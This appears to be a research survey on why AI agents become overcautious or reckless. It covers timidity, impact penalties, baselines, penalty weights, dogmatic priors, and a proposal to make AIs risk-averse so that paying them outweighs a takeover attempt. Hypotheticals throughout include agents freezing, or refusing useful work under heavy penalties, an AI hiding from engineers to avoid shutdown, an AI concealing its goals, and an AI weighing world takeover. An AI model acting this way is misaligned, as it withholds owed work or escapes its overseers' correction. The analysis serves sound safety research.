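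Timidity also makes distant events matter in strange ways. If the total value of good lives has a ceiling, then helping a billion people out of extreme poverty might be almost worthless because life went well in other galaxies long ago. Timidity can make an agent extremely averse to risk at ordinary probabilities, too. Suppose an agent must choose between two bets on a coin toss. Option A gives 10^10 years of happiness on heads and one hour of misery on tails, while option B gives 10^80 years of happiness on heads and two hours of misery on tails. If 10^10 years is close to the ceiling, a timid agent picks A to avoid the risk of an extra hour of misery.

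A limit on how bad things can get has the opposite effect, making an agent seek risks among terrible outcomes. If the suffering of 10^10 people is close to the limit, the agent would accept a coin flip that makes 10^80 people suffer instead if it lands heads and gives one person an extra enjoyable day if it lands tails.

Recklessness also has problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless theory must rank some gamble above every one of its possible outcomes, or sometimes rank one option below another even though it turns out at least as well whatever happens. Under weak assumptions, a reckless agent would also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite payoff. They don't claim to have found an acceptable solution.

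Timidity in Beckstead and Thomas's sense doesn't determine whether an agent behaves timidly, meaning that it fails to act when it should. The devil's customer with the bounded curve is timid in their sense but makes three risky trades. The vase robot is reckless about boxes if it gets 1 point for every delivered box, with no upper limit, yet it stands still when a broken vase would lower its score by 101.

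### Vast losses with tiny probabilities

*Negative recklessness* is the technical property closest to ordinary overcaution. Beckstead and Thomas define it as preferring a guaranteed bad outcome, however bad, to a tiny chance of something sufficiently worse. An expected utility maximiser has this property if there is no limit to how low an outcome's utility can be.

Suppose a robot earns 1 for a delivery, and there is a tiny probability that the delivery leads to a disaster that costs 10^9.

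| Probability of disaster | Expected cost | Value of delivering | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | delivers |
| 10^−9 | 1 | 0 | either |
| 10^−8 | 10 | −9 | nothing |

The choice depends on whether the probability is one in ten billion or one in a hundred million, and nobody could find out which by watching the robot. Ruling out a risk of one in a hundred million with 95% confidence would take about 300 million deliveries without a disaster, or more than 800 years at 1,000 deliveries a day. So the robot's behaviour depends on an estimate that comes almost entirely from whoever built its model of the world.

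The 2ε/(1 − γ) bound offers little protection here, because a probability difference of only about 0.00000001 changes the expected reward by 9.9.

A tiny chance of a vast outcome can also lead the robot to act. If a delivery also had a probability of 10^−8 of bringing a gain of 2 × 10^9, its value would rise by 20 and the robot would set off. And if the box contains medicine, standing still may also carry a tiny risk of disaster. The robot would then compare two probabilities that nobody can measure. It freezes only if its designer considered the disasters that action could cause but forgot those from inaction.

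One remedy is to cap the disutility of any outcome. With a cap of 10^6, a 10^−8 probability of disaster lowers expected utility by at most 0.01, so the robot makes the delivery. But the robot then treats all disasters beyond the cap as equally bad, so it will risk making one of them much worse, as in the example of the suffering billions.

Another remedy is to ignore very small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas object that this depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. A one-in-a-million disaster might come in a million slightly different versions, each unlikely enough to ignore. They consider a better version of the remedy that ignores the extreme ends of the whole range of outcomes, but it still needs a threshold. For the robot, a threshold also creates a larger jump. Suppose it ignores probabilities below 10^−9, and the disaster is a loss of 10^12. The expected loss from a delivery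 then drops from 1,000 just above the threshold to zero just below it, whereas the original robot's expected loss rose smoothly with the probability.

### Rechecking finished work

Caution can also keep an agent working after it has finished its task. AI safety researchers often discuss an agent with a limited goal that checks its work forever, because it can never be completely certain that it succeeded.

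Suppose a robot gets a utility of 1 if the storeroom contains at least 100 boxes, and 0 otherwise. The robot has delivered what it believes are 100 boxes, and is 99% sure it counted correctly. If there is a mistake, a recount has a 90% chance of finding and fixing it.

| Recounts so far | Remaining doubt | Gain from one more recount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.00009 |
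| 3 | 0.001% | 0.000009 |

If there is no penalty for recounting, the gain is always positive, so the robot never chooses the null action, which is to stop. Even a very small penalty makes it stop. With a penalty of 0.0001 per recount, the robot stops after two recounts, and with a penalty of 0.00001, it stops after three.

This example assumes that each recount catches 90% of the remaining errors. If all the recounts rely on the same faulty camera, recounting eventually stops reducing the doubt. The robot might then look for a second camera, or for someone to confirm its count, so its activity could spread beyond the storeroom.

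Beckstead and Thomas describe a related effect called "lingering doubt". In their example, people live in a utopia with a well-documented happy history, but historians can't completely rule out a conspiracy that hid a terrible past. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the history is true. Another would benefit only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. If value has a ceiling, the second policy can be better. Suppose the first would add 10^−9 to an almost perfect world, while the second would add 10^−3 to a mediocre one that has a probability of 10^−4. The second is then worth 10^−7 in expectation, a hundred times as much as the first. Similarly, when the recounting robot is nearly certain of success, it can gain only in the unlikely case where it failed.

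The recounting robot needs a different remedy from the vase robot, which does too little. A small penalty for inaction makes the vase robot more likely to do its work, but would make the recounting robot even less likely to stop. A small penalty for effort makes the recounting robot finish, but also makes the vase robot more likely to stay still.

### Inaction that comes from beliefs

In all the examples so far, a different utility function would have changed the agent's behaviour. An agent can also become permanently inactive because of its beliefs, even if its reward function is correct. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer program could produce. AIXI starts with a *prior*, an initial probability for each environment, updates these probabilities as it makes observations,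 and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow any chosen computable policy. If that policy is "always take the null action", the prior makes AIXI inactive. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so values, which are discounted averages of future rewards, do too. The construction has three steps.

1. Start with any ordinary mixture of environments, ξ. Define a new environment, ν, that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent does nothing, but gives a reward of zero for ever after it does anything else. Leike and Hutter call this "hell".
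2. Choose a small number ε, and give the agent a new prior in which ν has weight 1/2 and ξ has weight ε/2. After scaling the weights to add up to 1, the agent assigns probability 1/(1 + ε) to ν and ε/(1 + ε) to ξ.
3. Compare the two options. Doing nothing has the same expected value under ν and ξ. Acting is worth nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If the agent expects more than ε from doing nothing, it does nothing.

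If ε is 0.05, the agent is about 95% sure that acting leads to hell. Acting is worth at most 0.048, so the agent stays inactive as long as it expects an average reward above 0.05 from doing nothing.

While the agent is inactive, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so waiting can't change their relative probability. The agent would have to act to discover that hell doesn't exist. The Lerpa player that stopped playing after a few bad hands had a similar problem, although it learned its pessimism from experience instead of starting with it.

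The theorem requires the expected reward from doing nothing to stay above ε. If that reward falls low enough, the agent has little to lose and may act. Since ε can be as small as we like, a designer who wanted to keep the agent inactive could set ε below almost any positive reward.

The same construction works for any computable policy, including "always deliver the box", so the result doesn't suggest that inaction is more likely than any other behaviour. Leike and Hutter describe the priors as unlucky or adversarial choices, and don't estimate how often a real agent would have a similar one. But the result does show that an agent can be permanently cautious without a rigid reward function, and that correcting the reward function won't always fix the problem.

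Exploration may make an overcautious agent less so. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent randomly picks one of the environments it considers possible, according to their probabilities, and acts for a while as if that environment were real. An agent that gives the ordinary mixture of environments a weight of ε = 0.05 would pick it about 5% of the time, and might then discover that acting has no terrible consequences. The method is safe only if no mistake is permanent, because otherwise an agent that explores could lose everything.

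### Whose attitude to risk should an agent have?

Designers who want an agent to be cautious have to decide how cautious it should be. The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that this depends on whom the agent acts for. It could act for an individual user, such as the owner of a self-driving car, or for whoever controls many agents at once, such as the manufacturer or a regulator.

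Users are often risk-averse, and Thoma thinks this is not always irrational or immoral. An agent that represents a user should therefore be risk-averse too, or at least let the user choose. But a manufacturer considers thousands of similar choices together, and Thoma argues that it should make each agent risk-neutral because the total result is then almost certain to be better.

A person who refuses Rabin's small bet, an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, gives up $5 on average and avoids a 50% chance of losing $100. A company whose agents face 10,000 independent bets of this kind would gain $50,000 on average by accepting them all, with about a one-in-a-million chance of an overall loss. If the agents all share a flaw, however, their bets aren't independent and the company's total is much less certain.

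Whether a hesitant agent counts as timid can therefore depend on whose values its designer wants it to serve. Thoma's examples also include a robot nurse that has to decide whether a symptom justifies an alarm, where the cautious choice may be to raise one.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) similarly distinguishes AI agents that act as a user's representative, which should copy the user's attitude to risk, from off-the-shelf tools, whose attitude to risk developers should set or tightly limit. It describes two diners who both value one restaurant more than twice as highly as another and have a 50% chance of getting a table at the better one. One diner takes the chance, and the other books the worse restaurant. An AI assistant that knew only the utilities and probabilities would make the same booking for both.

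An expected utility maximiser may be unable to copy people's caution, whatever its utility function. In a well-known experiment that Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first choice implies that 0.11 × U($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × U($5 million), and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function fits both.

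Clatterbuck and colleagues also point out that reckless agents expose their developers to legal, reputational and moral liability. This gives developers a reason to prefer caution, which could help explain a general tendency towards inaction if one exists. But the incentive alone doesn't show that developers set penalties too high in practice.

### Making AI systems cautious on purpose

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, recommends training AI systems to be risk-averse about their own resources, such as money and computing power, as a safeguard in case their goals turn out to be wrong. Suppose an AI wants something its developers never intended and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the world if it tries. If it is risk-neutral, the developers would have to offer it more than half the world's resources to keep it from trying.

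Now suppose the AI's utility is 1 − e^(−0.01w), with w in dollars. Even the whole world is worth at most 1, so attempting a takeover is worth at most 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that the developers will keep a promise to pay it x dollars, cooperating is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). This exceeds 0.5 if x is at least 394. Spread over time at an interest rate of 10% a year, $394 is about 10 cents a day.

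This design uses timidity in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, since no takeover, however profitable, can make up for a slightly lower probability of success. The exact value of α matters little. Dividing it by 10,000 raises the necessary offer to about $3.9 million, which Forethought thinks could still be affordable. The AI's trust that it will be paid matters much more. If it puts the chance of payment at 50.1% instead of 51%, the necessary offer rises to $622, and at 50% no offer is enough.

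Too much caution can also make an AI less safe. Forethought compares a 51% chance of being paid $394 for cooperating with a 99% chance of stealing $10. The AI cooperates when α, its level of risk aversion, is 0.01, but steals the $10 when α is above about 0.07, because the chance of getting something then matters more than the amount.

Forethought argues that these systems could still be useful. Hedge fund traders are cautious with their own money, but their employers pay them in ways that encourage larger risks with the fund's money. Developers could pay AI systems in the same way.

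The proposal has a problem with instructions that carry a small risk of catastrophe. An AI that cares only about human welfare and is risk-averse about it might refuse a request that would almost certainly do great good but would slightly raise the chance of a terrible future. It might even try to make humanity extinct to rule out a worse outcome.

Forethought replies that payment reduces this problem because the AI could use the money to soften a catastrophe. A very risk-averse AI values that almost as much as preventing one. If it expects to receive and spend its payment in a fraction q of catastrophes, it will follow an instruction that multiplies the risk by up to 1/(1 − q), which is 2 if q is 50% and 10 if q is 90%. If the original risk is tiny, an instruction could multiply it by 1,000 or more, and the AI would need to be at least 99.9% sure that it could use its payment in a catastrophe.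 Forethought therefore advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal of simply maximising welfare.

A critic of the proposal suggested that training might make AI systems cautious about everything. A system hiding its real goals might then never take any risk, including the risk of accepting a deal. A co-author replied that a risk-averse system should be easy to persuade, since developers could promise it $1,000 with few conditions in return for revealing its goals.

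That reply works if training produces something close to the intended curve. At α = 0.01, $1,000 has a utility of 0.99995, so the AI has almost nothing more to gain by holding out. But the critic worried that training might produce something else, such as an AI that had learned to avoid anything unusual. That AI might see revealing its goals as the gamble and staying silent as safe, and a larger payment would not change that. Forethought reports that in its initial experiments, language models learned risk aversion at low stakes, and it carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to extremely high stakes. Forethought also lists timid and unambitious characters among those that such training might bring out, and recommends testing which ones appear.

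## Why impact penalties push agents towards doing nothing

An impact penalty makes an agent cautious about changing the world at all, while Forethought's proposal makes an AI system cautious about its own resources. Designers can't list everything a robot should leave alone, so they penalise it for any large change, including damage they never thought of. But nearly all useful work changes something, so the penalty can discourage that too.

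### A bounded goal and an unbounded penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the agent the utility function

U = u − μR

Here u scores the task, R measures the agent's impact, and μ is the *penalty weight*, which sets how much impact counts against the task. The penalty was meant for very powerful AI systems, which might take over the Earth's resources if told to make paperclips.

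Armstrong and Levinstein put an upper limit on the utility u but none on the impact penalty R. Without that limit, suppose an AI scored 1 for every paperclip and μ, the penalty's weight, was 10. A plan to make a billion paperclips with an impact of a million would score 990 million, far more than any modest plan. If u can't exceed 1, no amount of success makes up for that impact. They also want a score near the limit to be fairly easy to reach, so that the AI gains little by doing more.

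Because u is at most 1, there is also a limit on the impact the AI will accept. If doing nothing scores 0, acting is better only when μR is less than u. The AI will therefore reject any plan with an impact above 1/μ, however well the plan would do the task. Similarly, Rabin's agent refuses large bets because it could lose more utility than it could ever gain.

Because R has no upper limit, a tiny chance of a vast impact can also stop the AI from acting, just as a tiny chance of disaster stopped the delivery robot in the previous section.

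To measure R, Armstrong and Levinstein compare the actual world with one in which the AI never came on. They imagine that the "on" signal travels through a noisy wire and has a tiny chance of failing, so that the AI can assign probabilities to what would happen if the signal failed. In one version of R, they describe the world by millions or billions of varied details, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these details. A difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so this version of R can't either. If μ is below 1, a plan with a perfect task score therefore beats doing nothing, even if its impact is as large as possible.

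### Penalties for lost options

Later proposals measure impact by what the agent can still do afterwards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define how easily an agent can get from a state x to a state s as

reach(x, s) = highest expected value of γ^N

where N is the number of steps the agent needs and γ is a discount factor. If γ is 1, this is the probability of ever getting there. *Relative reachability* is the average loss of reachability, over all n states, compared with a *baseline* b, the state of the world against which the penalty measures change:

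penalty = (1/n) × Σ max(reach(b, s) − reach(x, s), 0)

Suppose a room contains two vases that nobody can repair once broken. Each is intact or broken, so there are four states, and the agent can reach all of them while both vases are intact. With γ at 1, breaking one vase makes two of the four states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking both makes three unreachable, for a penalty of 0.75. A simpler measure, *unreachability*, measures only how hard it is to return to the baseline. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the first vase breaks, so breaking the other adds no further penalty.

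*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, uses goals in place of states. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which can even be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to earn from it after taking action a in state s. The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

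where R is now the reward for the task, λ is the penalty weight and ∅ is the null action. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, worth 10 and 6 to the agent if it does nothing. An action that changes these to 7 and 8 has a penalty of (3 + 2)/16, or about 0.31, before multiplying by λ.

The penalty counts the rise from 6 to 8 as well as the fall from 10 to 7. Turner and colleagues include increases because an agent might avoid being switched off. An agent that hides from its engineers can pursue more goals than one they have shut down, so a penalty on decreases alone would not penalise the hiding. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that counting increases can also hinder desirable changes.

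In Turner and colleagues' simulations, reaching the goal ended the episode. The agent could then earn nothing from any auxiliary goal, so finishing the task had a reward of 1 and a penalty of λ. Finishing was therefore worth 0.01 at λ = 0.99 but −0.01 at λ = 1.01, so the agent never finished at the higher setting. The threshold at λ = 1 is partly a product of the simulation, because a real robot that has delivered a box can still do other things.

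### What counts as doing nothing

Researchers have mainly used three baselines, and each can produce its own kind of bad behaviour.

| Baseline | World used for comparison | Typical fault | When doing nothing has a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | as it was when the agent started | *interference*: the agent prevents changes it didn't cause | whenever the world changes by itself |
| Inaction | as it would be if the agent had never acted | *offsetting*: the agent undoes its own work | only after the agent has acted |
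| Stepwise inaction | as it would be if the agent had skipped its latest action | delayed effects go uncounted | never |

Krakovna and colleagues use a sushi restaurant to illustrate interference. A dish is moving along a conveyor belt towards a customer who will eat it. The agent is penalised for irreversible changes from the starting state, so it takes the dish off the belt to stop the customer eating it. To illustrate offsetting, they put a vase on the belt and reward the agent for saving it from falling off the end. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so the agent is penalised at every later step that the vase is intact. After collecting its reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties.

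The stepwise baseline penalises each action only once, which removes the reason for offsetting. But it can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline contains a broken vase too. The usual fix is to simulate taking the action and then doing nothing, and compare the result with doing nothing from the start.

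That fix can make an agent too cautious. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent that considers a jump but can't include its landing in the simulation. Similarly, a robot about to carry a box across a road would get a penalty for stopping in front of the traffic, even if it didn't intend to stop. Any plan that is safe when complete but dangerous when abandoned halfway has this problem. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating what the agent would actually do next.

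A bad baseline can also make an agent careless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road that will crash if the agent does nothing. The agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

The choice of baseline therefore affects whether errors lead to inaction. The sushi agent and the vase agent both do too much because the penalty gives them a reason to act. The stepwise baseline solves this by never penalising the null action, but this also makes it the baseline that most consistently favours doing nothing.

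### Choosing the penalty weight

Suppose a gardening robot can weed one bed, weed the whole garden, or spray everything with weedkiller. It scores each plan as utility − λ × impact.

| Plan | Utility | Impact | Score at λ = 4 | λ = 2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weed one bed | 3 | 1 | −1 | **1** | 2 | 2.8 |
| Weed the garden | 8 | 4 | −8 | 0 | **4** | 7.2 |
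| Spray weedkiller | 10 | 10 | −30 | −10 | 0 | **8** |

As λ falls, the robot switches from doing nothing to weeding one bed at λ = 3, then to weeding the whole garden at λ = 5/3, and then to using weedkiller at λ = 1/3. Each switch happens where λ equals the extra utility divided by the extra impact. For example, weeding the whole garden instead of one bed adds 5 to utility and 3 to impact, so the robot switches at λ = 5/3.

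*How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (TurnTrout, 2020) proves that the same pattern holds for any finite list of plans. TurnTrout is Turner's username on the forum where this work appeared. If λ is high enough, the agent picks a plan with the least possible impact, which is to do nothing if only the null action has zero impact. If λ is low enough, it picks a plan with the highest utility. Between these extremes, each plan is best over at most one continuous range of λ. As λ falls, each switch to a new plan gains less utility per unit of impact than the one before. In the garden example, the gains per unit of impact are 3, 1.67 and 0.33.

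So increasing the penalty weight λ can only push the agent towards less impact. But because the robot also has moderate plans available, λ has to increase ninefold, from 1/3 to 3, to move it from using weedkiller to doing nothing. If a designer gets λ wrong by 10%, the robot may do less weeding, but the error won't move it all the way from one to the other.

A designer can easily get λ wrong by more than 10%, because λ also converts units of impact into units of reward. Turner and colleagues show that if a designer multiplies the task reward by some number, they must multiply λ by the same number to keep the best policy unchanged. Suppose λ is 1 and the robot weeds the garden. If someone rescales the utilities to 30, 80 and 100 but leaves λ alone, the robot switches to weedkiller.

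### When every action has a large impact

Many real environments are chaotic, which means tiny disturbances grow into large differences. A robot that crosses a garden moves some air, and the weather months later may be completely different. If the penalty includes this difference, acting counts as a large impact even when the task is harmless.

Suppose this adds 20 to the impact of every plan except doing nothing:

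| Plan | Utility | Impact | Score at λ = 0.34 | Score at λ = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 |
| Weed one bed | 3 | 21 | −4.14 | −3.93 |
| Weed the garden | 8 | 24 | −0.16 | 0.08 |
| Spray weedkiller | 10 | 30 | −0.20 | **0.10** |

The robot sprays weedkiller at λ = 0.33 and does nothing at λ = 0.34. It never weeds just one bed. Weeding the garden is never the single best option, and it ties with spraying weedkiller and doing nothing only at exactly λ = 1/3.

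The extra 20 doesn't affect how the robot compares one active plan with another, since it adds the same amount to each. It only makes all of them worse than doing nothing. The moderate plans disappear gradually as the extra impact grows:

| Extra impact of acting | Does nothing if λ is | Weeds one bed | Weeds the garden | Sprays weedkiller if λ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 3 | 1.67 to 3 | 0.33 to 1.67 | below 0.33 |
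| 5 | above 0.89 | never | 0.33 to 0.89 | below 0.33 |
| 10 | above 0.57 | never | 0.33 to 0.57 | below 0.33 |
| 20 | above 0.33 | never | only tied | below 0.33 |
| 40 | above 0.20 | never | never | below 0.20 |

Lindner and colleagues call this problem the *inaction incentive*. In an environment that is very sensitive to the agent's actions, the agent does nothing unless λ is small, but the penalty may then be too weak to prevent real damage. They add that the problem is serious only if the environment is sensitive to ordinary actions, such as moving. If it is sensitive only to unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, the agent can avoid those and still do its job.

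Armstrong and Levinstein also point out that the news that a powerful AI has done anything at all could affect economic policy, philosophy and the future development of AI. If the AI can predict such effects, every action might have a large impact, and there might be no value of μ at which it does something useful and safe.

This is the clearest case so far of a small change in one number switching an agent between inaction and drastic action. The 2ε/(1 − γ) bound still applies to the score as written, and at λ = 1/3 the robot scores the same whether it sprays or stays still. But λ × impact is only a stand-in for the harm the designer wants to avoid. If the weedkiller would poison a neighbour's well, the difference between λ = 0.33 and λ = 0.34 could matter enormously, and the robot's score would not reflect that.

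Chaos inflates some impact penalties more than others, depending on what they measure. Suppose there are 100 possible weather patterns, of which the robot can reach 50 if it stays still and the other 50 if it moves. Relative reachability counts the 50 patterns the robot loses by moving but not the 50 it gains, so moving has a penalty of 0.5 even though the robot can reach just as many patterns either way. Attainable utility preservation may give a smaller penalty, because different weather next year probably doesn't change how well the robot could achieve an auxiliary goal such as stacking boxes. But if one of the auxiliary goals depends on the weather, moving is penalised again.

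Better prediction strengthens the incentive to do nothing. Suppose the penalty is the change in the probability of a storm. A robot with a crude weather model estimates a 10% chance of a storm whether or not it moves, so moving has no penalty. A robot with a perfect model might calculate that moving causes the storm and staying still prevents it, which is the largest possible change. An agent that behaved well in testing could therefore stop acting after its world model is upgraded, even if its reward function stays the same. Armstrong and Levinstein see an AI's limited predictive ability as helpful for this reason. Lindner and colleagues reply that designers shouldn't limit it on purpose, because an agent has to predict side effects to avoid them.

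A large penalty can also have no effect. Suppose the measure of impact can't go above 20, and the world is so chaotic that every option, including doing nothing, reaches this maximum. All four plans then lose the same 20λ, so the robot sprays weedkiller at any value of λ. The unreachability penalty had this problem in the sushi restaurant, where the agent couldn't return to the starting state whatever it did.

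If doing nothing keeps its impact of zero while every other plan reaches the maximum, weedkiller scores 10 − 20λ. The robot then does nothing when λ is above 0.5 and sprays when it is below. So a penalty that has reached its maximum makes an agent reckless if it also applies to doing nothing, and otherwise makes the agent switch abruptly from recklessness to inaction as λ rises.

### Loosening the penalty gradually

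Designers rarely know the right penalty weight in advance. They could start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful, but Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe. A designer might lower the weight a million times without the agent acting, and at the next step the agent might skip the useful plans and go straight to a dangerous one.

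TurnTrout (2018), in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, recommends this procedure anyway, stopping at the first system that is useful. TurnTrout's later work gives a condition under which it can't skip the useful plans. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, reasonable plans have utilities from l to h, and every catastrophic plan has at least c times the impact of any reasonable one. Let

B = (c − 1) × (h − l) / (1 − l)

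If B is greater than 1, a reasonable plan becomes best before any catastrophic one does as the designer lowers λ. From that point, the designer can divide λ by up to B before a catastrophic plan could become best. With c = 10, l = 0.4 and h = 0.7, B is 4.5, so a designer who halves λ at each step is certain to find a setting at which the agent acts without causing a catastrophe.

Steps of a fixed size are riskier, because subtracting 0.1 barely changes λ when it is 5 but halves it when it is 0.2. The starting value matters too, because B is only a ratio. TurnTrout suggests first allowing about as much impact as it takes to make one paperclip.

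Chaos removes this guarantee. If a reasonable plan has an impact of 1 and a catastrophic one has an impact of 10, and chaos adds k to both, the difference stays at 9 but the smaller impact rises to 1 + k. In the example, B falls from 4.5 to 4.5/(1 + k), which is below 1 when k is above 3.5. With the garden's extra 20, B is about 0.2.

The procedure also relies on people to notice when to stop. TurnTrout accepts a reader's objection that the procedure invites greedy reasoning, since someone with a slightly useful system will be tempted to allow a little more impact. Naiff and Goel (2023) add in *Low-impact agency* that the safe range may be unstable, and that people may not realise they have left it if the agent can foresee long-term effects that they can't.

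Designers can also replace the weight with a limit on impact. The robot then picks the plan with the highest utility within that limit. In the chaotic garden, it does nothing while the limit is below 21, weeds one bed once the limit reaches 21, weeds the whole garden from 24, and sprays weedkiller from 30. A limit can therefore select the moderate plans again, whereas no value of λ selects weeding one bed. Lindner and colleagues note that a penalty weight can be read as an implied limit, but the two are not interchangeable here.

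A limit does little to discourage impact below it. With a limit of 30, the robot would spray weedkiller even if that were only slightly better than weeding by hand. TurnTrout prefers a weight, partly because it tends to delay catastrophic plans for longer. That preference makes sense when harmless plans have a small impact, but less sense when all plans have a large one.

### Reducing the inaction incentive

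One remedy is to describe the world more coarsely, so that irrelevant differences disappear. For example, an agent that forecasts demand for an online shop can work with totals and ignore individual customers. Lindner and colleagues see two problems with relying on this. Chaos can also affect coarse features, such as whether it rains on a given day, and an advanced AI might replace its coarse description with a finer one to improve its predictions.

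Coarse features can also be the wrong ones to measure. Naiff and Goel discuss an AI that realises its actions will slightly shift the Earth, and that this will noticeably change the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass moved, this is a far greater impact than killing every human.

Averaging over chance events may work better. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. Because the voter eats apricots rather than biscuits, Alice wins instead of Bob. They argue that this shouldn't count as high impact, since many other minor events could have swung the result. Lindner and colleagues propose comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's action, averaged over all disturbances the agent doesn't cause. If the weather is equally sensitive to every passing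 bird, the robot's movement barely changes the odds of a storm. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no working version of this method.

This approach can miss harm that is spread thinly across many people. If a robot releases a poison that gives each of 1,000 people a 0.1% chance of falling ill, one person falls ill on average, but a penalty based on the largest change in any one person's chance of illness would be only 0.001. To capture the total harm, the designer would have to think beforehand to include a variable that counts all the victims.

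A more direct remedy is to penalise only harmful changes. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose two reactions are equally productive, worth 10 each, but one releases 5 units of toxic waste and the other releases 8 units of harmless gas. With a penalty of λ per unit, they score 10 − 5λ and 10 − 8λ. The AI picks the toxic reaction when λ is between 0 and 2, and shuts the plant down when λ is above 2. No positive λ makes it choose the harmless reaction. If only toxic waste counted, the AI would choose the harmless reaction at any positive λ.

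But someone then has to say which waste is toxic, and impact penalties were supposed to make such lists unnecessary. Attainable utility preservation can include these judgements through its auxiliary goals, but Lindner and colleagues warn that designers can get those goals wrong too.

Naiff and Goel hope that people will agree more easily about what is impactful than about what is good, so an AI might learn to recognise impact from human ratings. They suggest treating an action as impactful if anyone considers it so, even if others disagree. They think overestimating impact is safer than underestimating it, although it limits the agent more than necessary. This gives some support to the idea that errors lead to inaction more often than to recklessness, because these researchers recommend that designers err towards inaction. It doesn't show how often designers do so, or by how much.

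Designers can instead exempt desired effects from the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting the content of an AI's message. The AI could then give useful advice and would still have a reason not to influence the world in other ways, but the message itself could be dangerous.

They also propose dividing a task between two AIs. Suppose people need to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. An AI with a strong impact penalty would refuse to help, because saving the Earth would have a huge impact. So one AI calculates the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical one, and each is designed to consider only the unlikely case in which the other is switched off. The laser would miss in that case, so giving the correct coordinate would have little impact. Both AIs therefore answer correctly, and the laser hits the asteroid. The arrangement fails if either AI can detect that the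 other is running.

Lindner and colleagues also suggest that an agent could treat a high penalty as a reason to ask a person for feedback, instead of subtracting it from the score. The designer then doesn't have to settle every trade-off in advance. The gardening robot could show its owner the plan to weed the garden, with its impact of 24, and the owner could tell it to ignore the weather. But in a chaotic environment every plan would prompt a question, so the robot would also have to learn from the answers which kinds of impact don't matter.

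## Worst-case planning and uncertainty about the goal

A gardening robot that shows its owner each plan has a less rigid goal than one that subtracts a fixed penalty, because the owner can correct it. If a rigid goal makes an agent timid, an agent that is unsure of its goal should be less timid, but this depends on what the agent does with its uncertainty.

### Averaging several possible goals

Suppose an agent has several candidate utility functions, U₁, U₂ and so on, and gives them probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. If it is risk-neutral about which one is right, it scores an act A as

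Σ pᵢ × EUᵢ(A)

where EUᵢ(A) is the expected utility of A under candidate i. Expected utility is itself a weighted sum, so the order of adding makes no difference. The score is therefore the expected utility of A under a single function, the average Σ pᵢ × Uᵢ, and the agent behaves exactly as if it were certain of that average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give this as their reason for not simply maximising expected reward, since doing so would ignore the uncertainty they had worked to calculate.

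The vase robot that was unsure whether the penalty for a broken vase was 20 or 182 kept its old threshold. Averaging over the possible penalties also adds a second threshold, in how likely the agent thinks the larger penalty is. If p is the probability of 182, a delivery is worth 0.8 − 1.62p, so the robot delivers at p = 49% and does nothing at p = 50%.

The scale of each candidate utility function also matters, because multiplying one of several candidates by ten can change the agent's choice, whereas multiplying its only utility function by ten would not. At p = 50%, a delivery is worth 0.80 under one candidate and −0.82 under the other, for an average of −0.01. If the designer had written the first candidate in units a tenth the size, the same preferences would give 8 and −0.82, for an average of 3.59, and the robot would work. So someone has to decide how a point under one candidate compares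 with a point under another.

The equivalence with a single average goal breaks down once the agent can learn more. Asking what a vase costs gained the robot 0.40 at p = 50%, but the gain varies with p:

| Probability that the cost is 182 | Choice without asking | Value of that choice | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | delivers | 0.638 | 0.082 |
| 49% | delivers | 0.006 | 0.402 |
| 50% | nothing | 0 | 0.400 |
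| 90% | nothing | 0 | 0.080 |

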